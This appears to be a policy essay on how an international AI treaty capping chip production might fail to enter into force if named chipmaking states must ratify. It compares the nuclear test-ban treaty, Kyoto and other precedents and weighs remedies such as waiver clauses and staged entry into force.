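The last two rows compare countries one standard deviation below and above the average on an index that also covers courts and regional governments. The percentages themselves look too low, because at least 70 percent of the treaties in the raw data entered into force within five years. The difference between the two rows is better evidence that political checks slow ratification.

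The number of legislative chambers can be a misleading guide to how hard ratification is. Japan has two, yet all 15 of the investment treaties it had signed were in force when Haftel and Thompson wrote. Brazil had ratified none of the 14 it signed in the 1990s.

According to UNCTAD's *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, a summary by the same two researchers, both parties had ratified within two years in only half of all cases. If the two parties to each treaty were equally likely to ratify and acted independently, each would have had a 71 percent chance of ratifying within two years. The chance that three such states would all do so is only 35 percent. This rough extrapolation ignores differences between countries, but it suggests that a two-year target would be ambitious if three states had to ratify.

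An AI treaty would probably be slower than a typical investment treaty. Haftel and Thompson expect more resistance when a treaty requires large changes or concentrates its costs on organised interests, and a cap on memory chips would do both. They also found that countries with similar voting records at the United Nations ratified faster, which is discouraging for a treaty that includes both the United States and China.

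Governments also try not to sign investment treaties they cannot ratify. American negotiators told Haftel and Thompson that they begin talks expecting ratification and are usually surprised when a partner fails to ratify. A cabinet in The Hague or Seoul that signed an AI treaty under pressure from both great powers might be much less sure that its parliament would approve it.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 required states

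The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the treaty. The drafters wanted to include every state able to build a nuclear weapon without singling out India, Israel and Pakistan.

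The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all on the list, and all three had ratified by September 1999. Nine ratifications are missing:

- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

With 44 required states, failure was likely from the beginning. Even if each state had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only about 10 percent. But the states that have not ratified influence one another. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign before India, and Russia said it withdrew its ratification because the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, had not ratified.

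India had objected to being on the list, seeing it as an attempt to force it into the treaty. It blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India tested nuclear weapons less than two years later. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore get a chipmaking state's agreement before naming it as one that must ratify.

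Requiring three states to ratify is much less risky than requiring 44, as the nuclear test ban treaty does, and the three chipmaking states have a good record on arms control. The United States and China, which an AI treaty would also need, are more worrying because both signed the test ban in 1996 and neither has ratified it.

### What could a required state demand?

A required state can ask for concessions in return for its ratification. Haftel and Thompson note that states that held out together gained leverage over early ratifiers in the climate negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55 percent of the group's emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not enter into force without Russia and had little chance without Japan.

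Japan and Russia both made use of this. At talks in Bonn that July, Japan won a generous allowance for the carbon its forests absorbed, and it ratified the following June. Russia got its own forest allowance nearly doubled that autumn but still waited to ratify until November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for its entry into the WTO. The protocol took effect in 2005.

Under an AI treaty, South Korea could ask for a larger share of memory production, and the Netherlands could insist on issuing its own export licences. The last state to ratify would have the strongest bargaining position, so every required state, not only Japan and South Korea, would have a reason to wait.

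This power has limits. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence and would find it hard to block a treaty that Washington badly wanted. The other states could also give up on the missing ratification and negotiate a new agreement, as the remaining TPP members did. A chipmaking state would have much of its leverage even without a list, because the treaty's supporters need ASML's cooperation whether or not they name the Netherlands in the text. But the list would let the Dutch parliament stop the treaty for everyone, rather than only keep its own country out.

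### Could the treaty start without them?

The main argument for requiring all the chipmaking states to ratify is that a treaty without them would be easy to evade. If the Netherlands stayed out, ASML could equip new chip factories in other states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt worldwide, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

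A list of states that must ratify also reassures producers. South Korea's SK hynix would accept a cap on its output more readily if it knew that its competitors' home states would be bound from the same day.

However, the treaty could start before every chipmaking state has ratified, even if it eventually needs them all. On those estimates, a treaty between the United States and China could do without the Netherlands for some months, especially if Dutch ministers used their existing powers to refuse export licences in the meantime. If the treaty took effect only once every state had ratified, AI development would continue without limits until then. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely chip production is to spread to new suppliers, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

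The case for a strict list is therefore strongest for a duty that all states must accept together, such as a production cap, and weaker for export controls, which each state can begin to apply alone.

### Five ways to reduce the risk

Drafters could reduce the risk in several ways, each of which removes different veto points.

| Remedy | Veto points it removes | Veto points that remain |
|---|---|---|
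| Fewer required states | One state's power to stop the treaty for all the others | Each parliament's decision on its own state's membership |
| Waiver clause | The same, once a state decides to stop waiting | The same, plus each state's decision whether to waive |
| Provisional application | Other states' ratifications and, for some duties, prior parliamentary approval | Votes on inspection laws and final approval |
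| Entry into force in stages | Votes on inspection laws, during the first stage | Those votes, before the second stage |
| Deadline conference | None, unless it can change the conditions | All of them |

**Requiring fewer states** would help most. If any two of the three states were enough, and each had a 90 percent chance of ratifying, the treaty would enter into force 97 percent of the time, and the expected wait would fall from 22 months to 10. The Central American trade agreement with the United States similarly needed only the United States and one partner to take effect. Mansfield and colleagues describe how a presidential candidate in Costa Rica threatened to block it in early 2006. It still took effect between the United States and El Salvador that March, and Costa Rica joined in 2009 after a referendum.

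The drawback is that the missing state could be the one the treaty needs most. In the example with chances of 95, 95 and 60 percent, the state with the 60 percent chance would be absent in more than a third of the cases in which the treaty entered into force. Drafters could instead require ratification by states that together hold, say, 90 percent of world production. But only ASML makes EUV machines, so any such threshold for those machines would require Dutch ratification without naming the Netherlands. The Dutch government would notice, since its foreign ministry's treaty lawyers pay particular attention to clauses on entry into force, according to the Dutch reply to the Council of Europe.

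A waiver clause lets the drafters keep the full list of required ratifications without making every state wait for all of them. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set conditions for its entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region, but let each state waive them for itself. It entered into force in 1969 among the states that had waived them, although Cuba did not ratify until 2002. Under a similar clause, Japan could begin applying an AI treaty while South Korea waited for the Netherlands. A hold-out would then have less bargaining power. The clause should be in the original text, so that parliaments approve it with the treaty and governments can use it without a second vote.

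Provisional application can last for decades. Governments applied the main world trade agreement, the GATT, provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. In an AI treaty, provisional application would suit export controls but not compulsory inspections, which need new laws. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, so producers could not rely on provisional application for a cap that they accepted only because their competitors had.

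**Entry into force in stages** would let governments begin with duties that need no new laws. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their agreement and expect several agreements to cover its different parts. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to later agreements between each state and the IAEA. Japan could then ratify a first stage on export controls without waiting for an inspection law. The risk, as with splitting the treaty in two, is that the later stage never takes effect and chipmakers lose sales under limits that nobody can verify.

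If a treaty is not in force by a certain date, a deadline conference brings together the states that have ratified it. The test-ban treaty provides for one, and governments have met roughly every two years since 1999. The conferences can look for ways to speed up ratification, but they cannot remove a state from the list of those that must ratify. They have issued many appeals but have not brought the treaty into force. A conference would be more useful if it could activate a waiver or start the first stage.

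A deadline works better when the treaty will enter into force whether or not a particular state joins. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and Hungary's ratification, the 65th, in October 1996 fixed its entry into force for 29 April 1997. The United States, China and South Korea all ratified in the final week, partly because states outside the convention would face trade restrictions and have no vote in its new organisation. An AI treaty could create similar pressure by cutting non-members off from chips and chipmaking machines. SK hynix, Samsung and TSMC need ASML's machines, and ASML needs them as customers, so staying out would be very costly once most of their governments had joined, but much less so before then.
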